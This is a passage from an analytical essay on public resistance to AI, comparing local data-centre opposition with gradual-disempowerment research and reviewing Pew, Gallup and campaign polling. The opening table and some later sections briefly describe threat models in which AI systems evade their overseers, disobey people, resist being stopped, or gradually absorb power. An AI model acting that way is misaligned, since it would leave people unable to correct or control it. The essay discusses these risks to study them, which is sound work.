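| How | Money, lobbying and secret deals | Competition favours whoever replaces people | AI systems evade their overseers |
| When | Now | Over years or decades | Possibly within a short time |
| Must AI disobey anyone? | No | No | Yes |
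| What people lose | A say over their town, work and relationships | Influence over the economy, culture and the state | The ability to correct or stop AI |
| Main evidence | Contracts, utility bills, council minutes | Economic statistics, history, models | Laboratory tests and incidents |
| Remedy | Refused permits, moratoriums, taxes on AI companies | Institutions that still need people, and agreements between countries | Oversight, off switches, a ban on superintelligence |

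The views in the first column vary more than the table shows. Members of Pause AI mostly fear an active loss of control, and Joe Allen worries more about what people worship than about who owns the chips.

A "gradual" loss of control could still be fast by a campaigner's standards. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, most likely in the 2030s. This is one person's guess, but if he is right, it would happen within the working life of a data centre that a town approves today.

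### Billionaires or nobody

In December 2025, Food & Water Watch and more than 230 other groups asked Congress for a national moratorium. Jim Walsh of Food & Water Watch told Truthout that "a small group of wealthy and powerful tech companies" was pushing risks and costs onto the public. Schneier and Sanders call this concentration of wealth and power the "greatest existential risk" facing society now. Kulveit and colleagues think power might instead pass to AI systems, at the expense of people in general, because nobody could closely oversee work done so fast and on such a scale.

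Both could be right at different times, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend their AI profits lobbying for more automation. The industry has already begun this kind of spending. According to Brookings, the political fund Leading the Future started with $140 million to support pro-AI candidates, while the Guardrails Alliance, which employees of AI companies organised in opposition, collects small donations.

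Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, seems to hold both views. In *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the institute, he warns that power is concentrating in "a handful of billionaires and their machines". His study *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent AI agents would absorb power rather than grant it. If so, the billionaires won't be able to keep the power they are racing to gain.

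The disagreement matters most for remedies. If the problem is the companies' power, taxing them or building the "public AI" that Schneier and Sanders want would return some of that power to the public. If the problem is that institutions stop needing people, a government that owned its AI could drift away from its citizens' interests just as a company could.

The popular and academic arguments also need different evidence. Campaigners can point to a signed non-disclosure agreement or a political donation from a named donor. Kulveit and colleagues think the milder form of disempowerment could look like prosperity, with fast growth, less crime and a flourishing human culture. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who are marginal in the states they live in even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. No document would record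 a loss like that. A quiet data centre that covered its own costs would therefore remove much of the campaigners' evidence without weakening the academic argument.

### The test cases again

A campaigner who argues from consent would not object to the messages case, because the woman chose to let an assistant write for her. Allen and Pope Leo would object on other grounds. Researchers on gradual disempowerment would care little about one woman, but more if her friend also had an assistant read and answer her letter. If most people did this, much of what friends now say to each other would pass between AI systems, and the customs of friendship could change without anyone intending it.

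If town officials sign a secret deal for a data centre, a defender of local consent sees a clear wrong. A researcher on gradual disempowerment would see an ordinary political failure with people on every side, and would probably be reassured if voters then removed the council. If the town instead approves the data centre in an open vote, the complaint about consent disappears, but the researcher would still be concerned because the computers will replace just as much human labour.

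Maine's governor faced this difference when she vetoed the legislature's moratorium. Brookings reports that she did so because it did not exempt a particular project with strong community support. That is a good reason if local consent is what matters, but it hardly addresses the danger that the country will stop needing its workers.

Two further cases show the difference between the arguments more clearly. In one, an AI company's systems do exactly what its owners want, and the owners want to replace half the country's clerks and get friendly senators elected. A campaigner would be extremely alarmed, but nobody has lost control of an AI system, because the owners can still switch it off. Whether this counts as gradual disempowerment depends on whether humanity has kept its power if only a few owners hold it.

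The other case is the rich society, in which AI does all the work and people decide little, except that here people voted for it. In a fair election, a large majority chose to let AI run the economy and the government, knowing that they would soon be unable to take over again. The argument from consent gives no obvious reason to object, because everyone affected had a say. A researcher on gradual disempowerment would consider it close to the worst case. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Their test is whether the next parliament could really undo the decision. If it could, people have delegated a great deal but have not been permanently disempowered.

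A defender of consent can reply that a permanent decision also affects everyone born later, who had no vote. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man can't use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the thing that justifies letting him choose. These voters would also be giving up their descendants' freedom. The reply works, but it is very different from the argument made at a zoning meeting, because it lets people not yet born overrule the people who attend.

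### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence meant to satisfy both sides. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable and strong public support for going ahead. Safety researchers want the first condition, and the second is for people who complain that nobody asked them. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon among the first signatories.

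*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 is much longer. The institute gathered a coalition in New Orleans in late January to settle the text, which has 33 clauses under five headings. The first four headings correspond fairly closely to the four things that critics of AI fear losing:

| Heading | Main concern | One of its clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | Human control over AI systems | Powerful AI systems must have an off switch |
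| Avoiding Concentration of Power | Collective self-government | Decisions about AI's role in changing work and civic life need democratic support |
| Protecting the Human Experience | Human identity | AI should not supplant family, friendship or faith communities |
| Human Agency and Liberty | Personal autonomy | AI should empower its users, not enfeeble them |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | Legal redress | Executives should face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm |

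The clauses draw on both the popular and the academic arguments. One repeats the October call for a ban on superintelligence. The clause on enfeeblement reflects the worry about deskilling, and a ban on legal personhood for AI matches Pope Leo's position. "Avoid Societal Lock-In" comes closest to the gradual disempowerment argument, since it rules out AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". Its drafters put it under concentration of power, next to clauses against monopolies and bailouts, although a society could lock itself in without a monopolist.

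The signatories are an unusual mixture. Hardin lists organisations including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen, and individuals including Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. By 5 December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, including Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead AI work at Microsoft. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the institute's efforts "AI doomerism" and say they would help China.

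The Declaration could attract so many signatories partly because it leaves a lot open. No clause mentions data centres, water or electricity, so people can sign it whatever they think of a moratorium. The printed version states only that signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, used the same phrase and issued its own statement that work is an essential part of human dignity. That differs from the Declaration's clause on shared prosperity, which a government could meet by sending everyone a cheque. People without jobs would still lack the dignity that the AFL-CIO ties to work.

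The Declaration's first clause says that humanity must stay in control and that people should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI. A majority that freely voted to delegate everything would be exercising that choice but breaking the clause on lock-in. The Declaration doesn't rank its clauses, so it doesn't settle which should prevail. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether the public had accepted superintelligence, or whether one country's public could decide for other countries.

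It is also unclear how to make any of this last, since many clauses forbid an outcome without removing the competition that leads to it. Kulveit and colleagues favour limits on AI but expect them to serve mostly as "stopgaps". A company gains more by getting round a limit when that limit costs it more profit.

### Does talk of extinction help the companies?

The coalition is less united than its list of signatories suggests. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about labour and technology, said that Bernie Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left" (Understanding AI, *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*). One reason is that some people suspect AI companies like such talk. The linguist Emily Bender called the companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draw attention away from environmental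 damage and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

In a Democratic congressional primary in New York, political funds linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the argument over AI safety. Schneier and Sanders think both companies profit either way from the "mystique" of products so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important challenge.

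AI companies have given people reason to be suspicious by warning of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up the technology they say could cause it. Critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But a warning can be true even if companies profit from it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about catastrophic risks from AI in the early 2000s, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of why investment and alarm rose together: ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment caused the alarm.

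The term "unsubstantiated" is also out of date. Bender co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the best-known case that language models are less capable than they seem. The writer Andy Masley argues that its criticisms no longer seem to fit current models.

Researchers can test whether the warnings distract people. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about readers, but it doesn't show how regulators and funders divide their attention. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI obscure well-documented harms.

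The charge of flattery weakens the argument about gradual disempowerment less than the one about rogue superintelligence, because critics like Merchant already complain about layoffs, lobbying and benefits offices with no one to appeal to.

### Are data centres the wrong target?

The objection from the other direction is that the protesters are fighting the wrong thing. Masley, who is known for correcting exaggerated claims about AI's water and energy use, is also very worried about advanced AI. He thinks the backlash against data centres is neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he is unsure. His main reasons are these:

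- Developers who lose in one county usually find another. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody builds the blocked data centres elsewhere.
- Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and as far as he knows no local refusal has stopped one. Refusals mostly make AI slower and dearer to use, while the training he fears goes on.
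- A politician who bans data centres can take credit for being tough on AI, and voters may then see less need for laws on the models themselves.

He would change his mind about a national moratorium if it came with strict export controls, a combination he thinks could be good policy. Sanders's bill includes both. But Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* notes that the bill never defines "safe" or discusses how to reach an international treaty. The article also describes traditional AI safety as "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI.

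The largest AI safety protest in American history, "Stop the AI Race", drew about 200 people in San Francisco on 21 March 2026. But in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents, hundreds of them came to a single planning meeting about a data centre in September 2025. More than a hundred people spoke, until after two in the morning, and almost two-thirds of them brought up water.

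Safety advocates disagree about whether to seek these people as allies. In a post about Pause AI, da Rui and Fournes argue that safety advocates have badly neglected building a mass movement. The researcher Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, argues against trying to build one, because he thinks the issue is poorly suited to a broad coalition. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to the London march in February and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and generically hostile to big technology companies. The two camps backed rival candidates in a North Carolina primary, where a political fund led by an AI safety advocate supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat the candidate Sanders had endorsed.

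Masley's distinction between training and use is a strong objection if the danger is a rogue system, because that system would come from the training campuses. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment. AI displaces people when companies use it, and they use less of it when it costs more. If enough refusals to host data centres doubled the price of running AI, some workers would keep their jobs longer. But local refusals are nowhere near that effective. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line.

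### Have people noticed?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice AI eroding their autonomy and act together to stop it. Jedlička thinks this greatly underestimates how much people would resist, and the movement against data centres is the first large test of which view is right.

The opposition to data centres clearly supports Jedlička on one point, since people have not been passive. Spotlight PA (2026) counts some 1,500 planned data centres that local groups are opposing. Politicians have responded to voters. In 2025 Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, boasted about Amazon's plan to invest $20 billion in his state. But in August 2026, facing an opponent who promised to halt data centres, he condemned "predatory developers" and signed an order imposing strict requirements on them, Axios reported.

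It is less clear what the protesters noticed. Spotlight PA describes a series of separate fights, in which one person comes about light pollution and another about existential risk. Yglesias (2026), in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real*, argues that sceptics of data centres are worried about local effects, not AI. People can hear a cooling fan and read an electricity bill, but a fall in how much their government needs them is much harder to see. So although the movement is good evidence that people resist visible harms, it is weak evidence that they would notice their government needing them less.

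The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 is a better test, because the writers saw that AI might replace them and acted before it had. They won a contract under which studios may not use generative AI to replace writers. This counts against any claim that people will let themselves be replaced. But the strike worked because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage.

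Changes in culture may be the hardest to resist. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise a loss of economic or political power, but that a cultural loss is hidden from them because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. If AI companions changed what people wanted from friendship, those people might feel only that their tastes had changed. The paper overstates this, since Allen, Pope Leo and the Declaration's drafters have all noticed and objected. The claim is more plausible for people who grow up after the change and have nothing to compare it with.

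### How long could resistance last?

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, opponents of AI have more power now than they will have later, because strikes and protests become less effective as AI takes over people's work. Votes would probably keep their influence longest, as the political strength of pensioners suggests, but the paper describes a future in which people still vote and their votes make little difference.

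Rules would also become more expensive to keep. Suppose a law requires a human official to approve every refusal of a benefit claim. While AI makes many mistakes, the law adds little to the government's costs, because the government would want someone to check the decisions anyway. Once AI makes fewer mistakes than the officials, their checks would seem a needless expense, and ministers would have a reason to repeal the law each time they set a budget.

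Opponents would also face more people with something to lose. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend the industry because their jobs depend on it. The construction unions that want to build data centres may be an early example, as might a town that came to rely on a data centre for its taxes. He expects people who have lost work or freedom to form an opposing bloc, and doesn't predict which bloc would win.

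Neither side gives a date, and AI might stay too weak or too expensive for the theory to apply. But the theory suggests that opponents should use their present strength to win protections that will last if they lose that strength. New York's pause on permits lasts only a year, and a later governor could withdraw Shapiro's order, whereas a treaty would be harder to undo. The writers' contract comes up for renewal every few years, and the terms they can get each time will depend partly on how well AI can write by then.

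## How public opinion on AI has developed, and what moves it

The Americans who voted against data centres in November 2026 belong to a public that has been uneasy about AI for more than three years. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, has asked adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. They can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned than excited:

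| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

### The jump of 2023

Nearly all of the national rise came between a survey in mid-December 2022 and the next one, which ended in early August 2023. The figure has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small could be due to chance. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the 2021 question, unlike later ones, described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do. The change in wording can't explain the jump, because Pew had already dropped the description by December 2022, when the figure was still 38%.

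OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey. In the following months it released GPT-4, and prominent researchers called for a pause in AI development and warned of human extinction. The polls can't separate the effects of these events, but the extinction warnings probably weren't the main cause. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are only a rough guide, since people can worry about something without looking it up.

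The national figure has been flat since 2023, but the trend differs by age. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Figures for a single age group are less precise than national ones, but both changes are too large to be due to chance.

Fear for jobs is the obvious explanation for the rise in concern about AI among the young. The share of all adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and among those under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%. But it also rose from 69% to 72% among people aged 50 to 64, while their general concern about AI fell by nine points, so expecting job losses evidently doesn't make everyone more worried. It may matter more to someone about to look for a first job than to someone close to retirement.

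Greater use of AI hasn't made people more comfortable with it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults found that 49% used a chatbot and 24% used one every day. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. They were less pessimistic about the effect on themselves, with 31% expecting it to be negative and 23% positive. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

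These figures count against the optimists' argument that widespread use proves people want AI. Younger adults use chatbots the most, and they are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. A person can find a chatbot useful and still wish AI were spreading more slowly, as with the job applicants who all use AI because the others do.

### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2021, 45% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 31% of Democrats. By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. The share had risen by 5 percentage points among Republicans and 20 among Democrats.

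Republicans and Democrats have also changed places on trusting the government to regulate AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in it, up from 62% in 2024, and that Democrats were now the more sceptical party. The Next Web (2026) cites an earlier Pew survey, from March 2025, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. President Trump had returned to office that January, so the answers may partly reflect who was in government. Distrust of regulators may therefore not be a settled view about AI, and the difference between the parties could reverse again after the next presidential election.

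### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it, according to NASCUS's *ICYMI* (2026), a summary of Pew's findings. In Pew's 2025 survey of all 25 countries, the median share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

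One possible explanation is that workers elsewhere have more protection. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a European Union survey in which more than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, and note that labour protections are generally stronger in Europe than in America. Italy doesn't fit this explanation, because its workers have far more legal protection than Americans but are just as concerned.

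A newer study by Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) covers fewer countries in more depth. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, tested what they knew about automation and recorded whether they signed online petitions. It found that people knew little about automation, were generally pessimistic about jobs and wanted the government to act. Even so, AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in the three countries. Parties usually divide over who should pay for something or who should make concessions, and most governments have not yet put such a choice to voters.

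### Seven in ten against a data centre nearby

The polling company Gallup first asked Americans about data centres in March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed building data centres for AI in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 7% were strongly in favour. In the same survey, Gallup asked a parallel question about a nuclear power plant, which 53% opposed. Opposition to a nuclear plant has never been above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

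The comparison doesn't show that people think data centres are more dangerous than reactors, because a nuclear plant supplies electricity, while a data centre uses it and may raise the price. Gallup's question also mentioned AI, so the 71% could include people who dislike AI but would not mind a similar building that stored hospital records. Asking half the sample about "data centres" without mentioning AI would have helped to separate opposition to AI from opposition to the buildings.

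In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share about costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself. Waging Nonviolence also lists a lack of community consent among the main reasons, but Gallup's summary doesn't mention it, so few people can have given that reason.

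The reasons most opponents give for objecting to data centres are about having one nearby and have little to do with AI. But people mainly answer an open question with the first reason that comes to mind, and water is easier to explain to an interviewer than a vague dislike of where society is going. Another Gallup result suggests that environmental worries don't fully explain the opposition. Among people who said they were not worried about the quality of the environment, 52% still opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 78% of those who were worried.

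Supporters mostly hoped for economic benefits, and 55% of them mentioned jobs, although a finished data centre often employs fewer than 100 people. Majorities of both parties were opposed, but 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. Urban and rural residents hardly differed. Opposition was highest in the Midwest, at 76%, and lowest in the West, at 63%.

### Do people worry about autonomy?

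The poll questions closest to the arguments about identity and autonomy come from a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked whether AI would make people better or worse at three things:

| | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% |
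| Solving problems | 38% | 29% |

Some 57% of respondents rated the risks of AI to society as high. Asked to explain why in their own words, they most often said that AI would weaken human skills and connections. This is good evidence that many people already fear what Joe Allen and Pope Leo describe. Respondents also made a distinction much like the one in the identity argument, between activities where the result matters most and activities where it matters who does them. About three-quarters would give AI at least a small role in forecasting the weather, but 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God.

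About six in ten respondents wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and only 17% were comfortable with the control they had. These answers aren't necessarily a demand for personal autonomy, because "control" could mean many things. One person may want to switch off the AI summaries in her search results, another to appeal to a human when software rejects his loan application, and a third to keep her medical records private. They could all want these things without worrying that AI will stop them from judging by their own values.

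British evidence suggests that privacy is a major influence on public opinion about AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, 42% of whom deliberately limited their use of AI. Their reasons were largely privacy and security, and some were otherwise positive about AI. Kate Devlin, who directs the institute behind the survey, argues that people need meaningful ways to consent to AI, including a way to opt out where it matters.

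Some of the worry about control may have little to do with AI in particular. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, report that respondents saw technological change as something that happens to them, and conclude that most people regard AI as one part of a system that already works against them. If this is right, an AI company could make its chatbot much safer for users' autonomy and still face nearly as much hostility.

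### Other people's relationships and one's own

People worry much less about AI's effects on themselves than about its effects on others. In 2025, half of Pew's respondents said AI would make people worse at forming relationships. But only 7% of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that their own use of chatbots hurt their relationships, and 6% said it helped. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so that 7% is about one in seven users. More adults said chatbots helped their creativity (21%) than hurt it (11%), although the two groups were about equal among those under 30.

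Travis M., in *Study Report*, found the same pattern in a study for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology. Of 403 American participants, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about the effects on themselves.

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described something similar, the third-person effect: people tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves. They may be exaggerating the harm to others, whom they know mostly from the news, or missing the harm to themselves. In the study of conversations with Claude, users who had taken up false beliefs rated those conversations more favourably than average, so a survey asking them about harm would probably have missed it. The questions also differ, since one is about what AI will do to people in general and the other is about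 what chatbots do for the respondent now.

The Clearer Thinking study then asked participants to rate 16 concerns about AI, from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Jobs came fourth and the concentration of power fifth. The concern closest to gradual disempowerment, "ceding of more and more control to AIs", was seventh. The top three were clearly ahead of nearly all the others, but many of the other ratings were too close to rank with confidence.

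Threats to autonomy and self-government therefore rank fairly high when they come from somebody with bad intentions, such as a swindler or a dictator. People seem less worried about a loss of control that nobody intends, which is what Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe. But participants who worried about one thing tended to worry about everything, and a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Many people may have one overall attitude to AI rather than 16 separate opinions about it.

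### Which arguments make people act?

Campaigners want to know what would persuade people to sign a petition or go to a meeting. The Seismic Foundation and Social Change Lab have each tested this. The table sets their studies beside Clearer Thinking's, which only asked about concern:

| | Clearer Thinking | Seismic Foundation | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 403 Americans | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
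| Task | Rate 16 concerns | Choose between 18 messages on six themes | Read about AI harms, then report willingness to act |
| Strongest | Misinformation | Jobs, then children | Environmental harm |
| Superintelligence or extinction | 13th of 16 | Last of six | Last of 11 |
| Was the environment an option? | No | No | Yes |

The last row explains much of the disagreement. Two of the three studies did not include environmental harm, so it could not rank first in them. Travis M. acknowledges this, noting that the effects of data centres became more prominent in public debate during the study.

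Seismic used maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw four of the 18 messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. In the simplest version of the method, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as most compelling minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times they saw it. A message seen 1,000 times, and picked as most compelling 300 times and least compelling 200 times, would score 0.1. The method prevents people from rating every message highly. But it only ranks messages against each other, so even the top message might change hardly anyone's opinion.

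It also relies on people knowing what would move them, and they are often wrong. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a test of climate advertisements on 350,000 people. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent advertisements that told them what to do worked better.

Social Change Lab's trial was stronger in this respect because it assigned arguments at random and registered its plan in advance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post about the trial, gives some of its scores for willingness to act: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. These are index scores, so they don't mean that seven times as many people would act on the environment as on extinction. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so some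 of the willingness was genuine, but signing a petition takes much less effort than spending an evening at a zoning meeting.

The people who ran these studies also had an interest in the results. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, sought money for research that campaigners could use. It listed the Climate Emergency Fund, which supports groups fighting data centres, among the lab's recent funders. Registering the plan in advance makes it harder to adjust the analysis to please a funder, but the researchers still chose the wording of each argument. A vivid paragraph about water could outrank a dull one about extinction because of the writing rather than the subject. The proposal also warns that messages that work in an experiment may fail elsewhere.

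### Anger and extinction

Anger was the emotion most closely linked to willingness to act in Social Change Lab's trial. The researchers assigned the arguments at random but not the emotions, so the link may exist because people already inclined to protest get angry more easily. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, which examined nearly 1.3 million posts on X linking to 24,785 petitions, gives another reason for caution. Posts that expressed outrage spread further, which brought the petitions more signatures, but among posts that had spread equally far, those with more outrage were associated with fewer signatures.

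Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction does so badly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. These findings are well known in psychology, but most of the research behind them isn't about AI.

The campaign against nuclear weapons does not easily fit this explanation. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York to demand disarmament, and many of them feared the end of civilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was easy to imagine because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. This is plausible, and it implies that a serious AI accident could quickly change how people respond to warnings of extinction.

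Experiments on vivid messages give mixed results. In Clearer Thinking's study, giving half of the participants a longer description of each concern, with examples, made no detectable difference to how worried they were. But *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that stories about AI harms raised concern among 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and that stories about individual victims raised it more than statistical ones. The results are compatible if a story about one person affects readers in a way that a list of examples doesn't.

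### Why the biggest worry may not bring people out

Jobs are among the most common worries about AI, yet they scored well below the environment in Social Change Lab's trial. Seismic's focus groups suggest this is because people, though they cared deeply about their jobs, often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, and rarely connected the risk with politics. Someone worried about being replaced may therefore sign up for a course rather than go to the council, as she might if she were worried about the water supply.

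Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 60 worry about losing work to AI, and 3 of them would go to a meeting on AI. Another 30 worry about a data centre's use of water, and 10 of them would go. A poll would rank jobs far above water, but most people at the meeting would have come because of water.

Residents can also ask officials to refuse a data centre's permit, but there is no comparable local decision about superintelligence or the slow decline of friendship. So a low score for willingness to act may partly reflect how little people think they can do, and doesn't show that they consider the danger unimportant. The score could rise if a legislature took up a bill on the subject.

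None of these tests clearly included autonomy as an option. Surveillance, manipulation and harm to relationships each cover part of it, but none is the same as losing the ability to judge for oneself. The studies therefore can't show whether a well-made argument about autonomy would change people's opinions.

### An 80% majority and the question behind it

The largest majorities come from a poll for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 1,004 likely voters chose between two visions of AI. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them; humans stay in charge; society prevents concentrations of power; children, relationships and privacy have strong protection; and companies answer for the harm they cause. In the second, progress is fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and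 testing, and markets decide what works. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%. Support for it was 89% among Harris voters and 73% among Trump voters.

The first statement contains at least five attractive ideas, so a respondent who cared about only one had a reason to choose it. The second mentions none of the possible benefits of fast progress, such as new medicines or cheaper services. Neither statement suited someone who wanted both fast development and strict liability for companies. The result shows that few voters want AI companies left mostly to themselves, but it doesn't show that 80% would support each part of the first statement or accept the drawbacks of putting it into practice.

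The poll also asked about specific policies. For example, 83% agreed that people must be able to shut powerful AI systems down promptly, and 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely, while 9% disagreed. These questions are clearer, but they don't mention drawbacks either. A Gallup poll from October 2025, which the LessWrong post cites, did mention a drawback, and 80% of Americans still wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The institute's wording probably makes people's views look more settled than they are, but it doesn't seem to have created the majority.

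Small choices in the design of neutral polls also affect their results. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did so in 2026. If Pew had made them choose and they had split evenly, it would have reported that about 70% of people were more concerned than excited and 28% were more excited than concerned. The name of a problem can also change how highly it ranks. "AI relationships", meaning bonds with AI companions, came 15th of 16 in Clearer Thinking's list. But in Seismic's survey, 60% were worried about AI's effect on relationships, slightly more than the 57% who were worried about jobs.

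Question wording may also explain why sources disagree about whether people have become less afraid of losing control of AI. The LessWrong post says Seismic found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who also draw on Seismic's research, say it has held steady at around 60%. Neither claim establishes a trend unless pollsters asked similar samples the same question each time.

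### Could the public be wrong?

Most arguments about AI and autonomy include predictions, and a majority can be wrong about the future. In Pew figures from 2024 cited by The Next Web, 56% of AI experts thought AI would be good for the country over the following two decades, compared with 17% of the public. Experts know more about the technology, but many of them also earn their living from it, and their technical knowledge doesn't make them authorities on friendship or local government.

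Boffa and colleagues found that people knew little about automation, and critics sometimes attribute public concern about AI to ignorance. In the Clearer Thinking study, however, people who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried than others. This evidence is weak, since people judge their own knowledge badly, but it does not support the idea that concern would disappear if everyone learned more.

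How much a poll matters depends on the argument. The claim that chatbots weaken people's judgment needs tests of judgment. A survey can't replace them, because people whose judgment had weakened might not know it. Polls are more useful for arguments about human identity, which partly concern what people value. If most people said they would be just as happy with a simulated friend, the claim that human friendships matter to them would be hard to defend. They have not said this, and half of Americans expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships.

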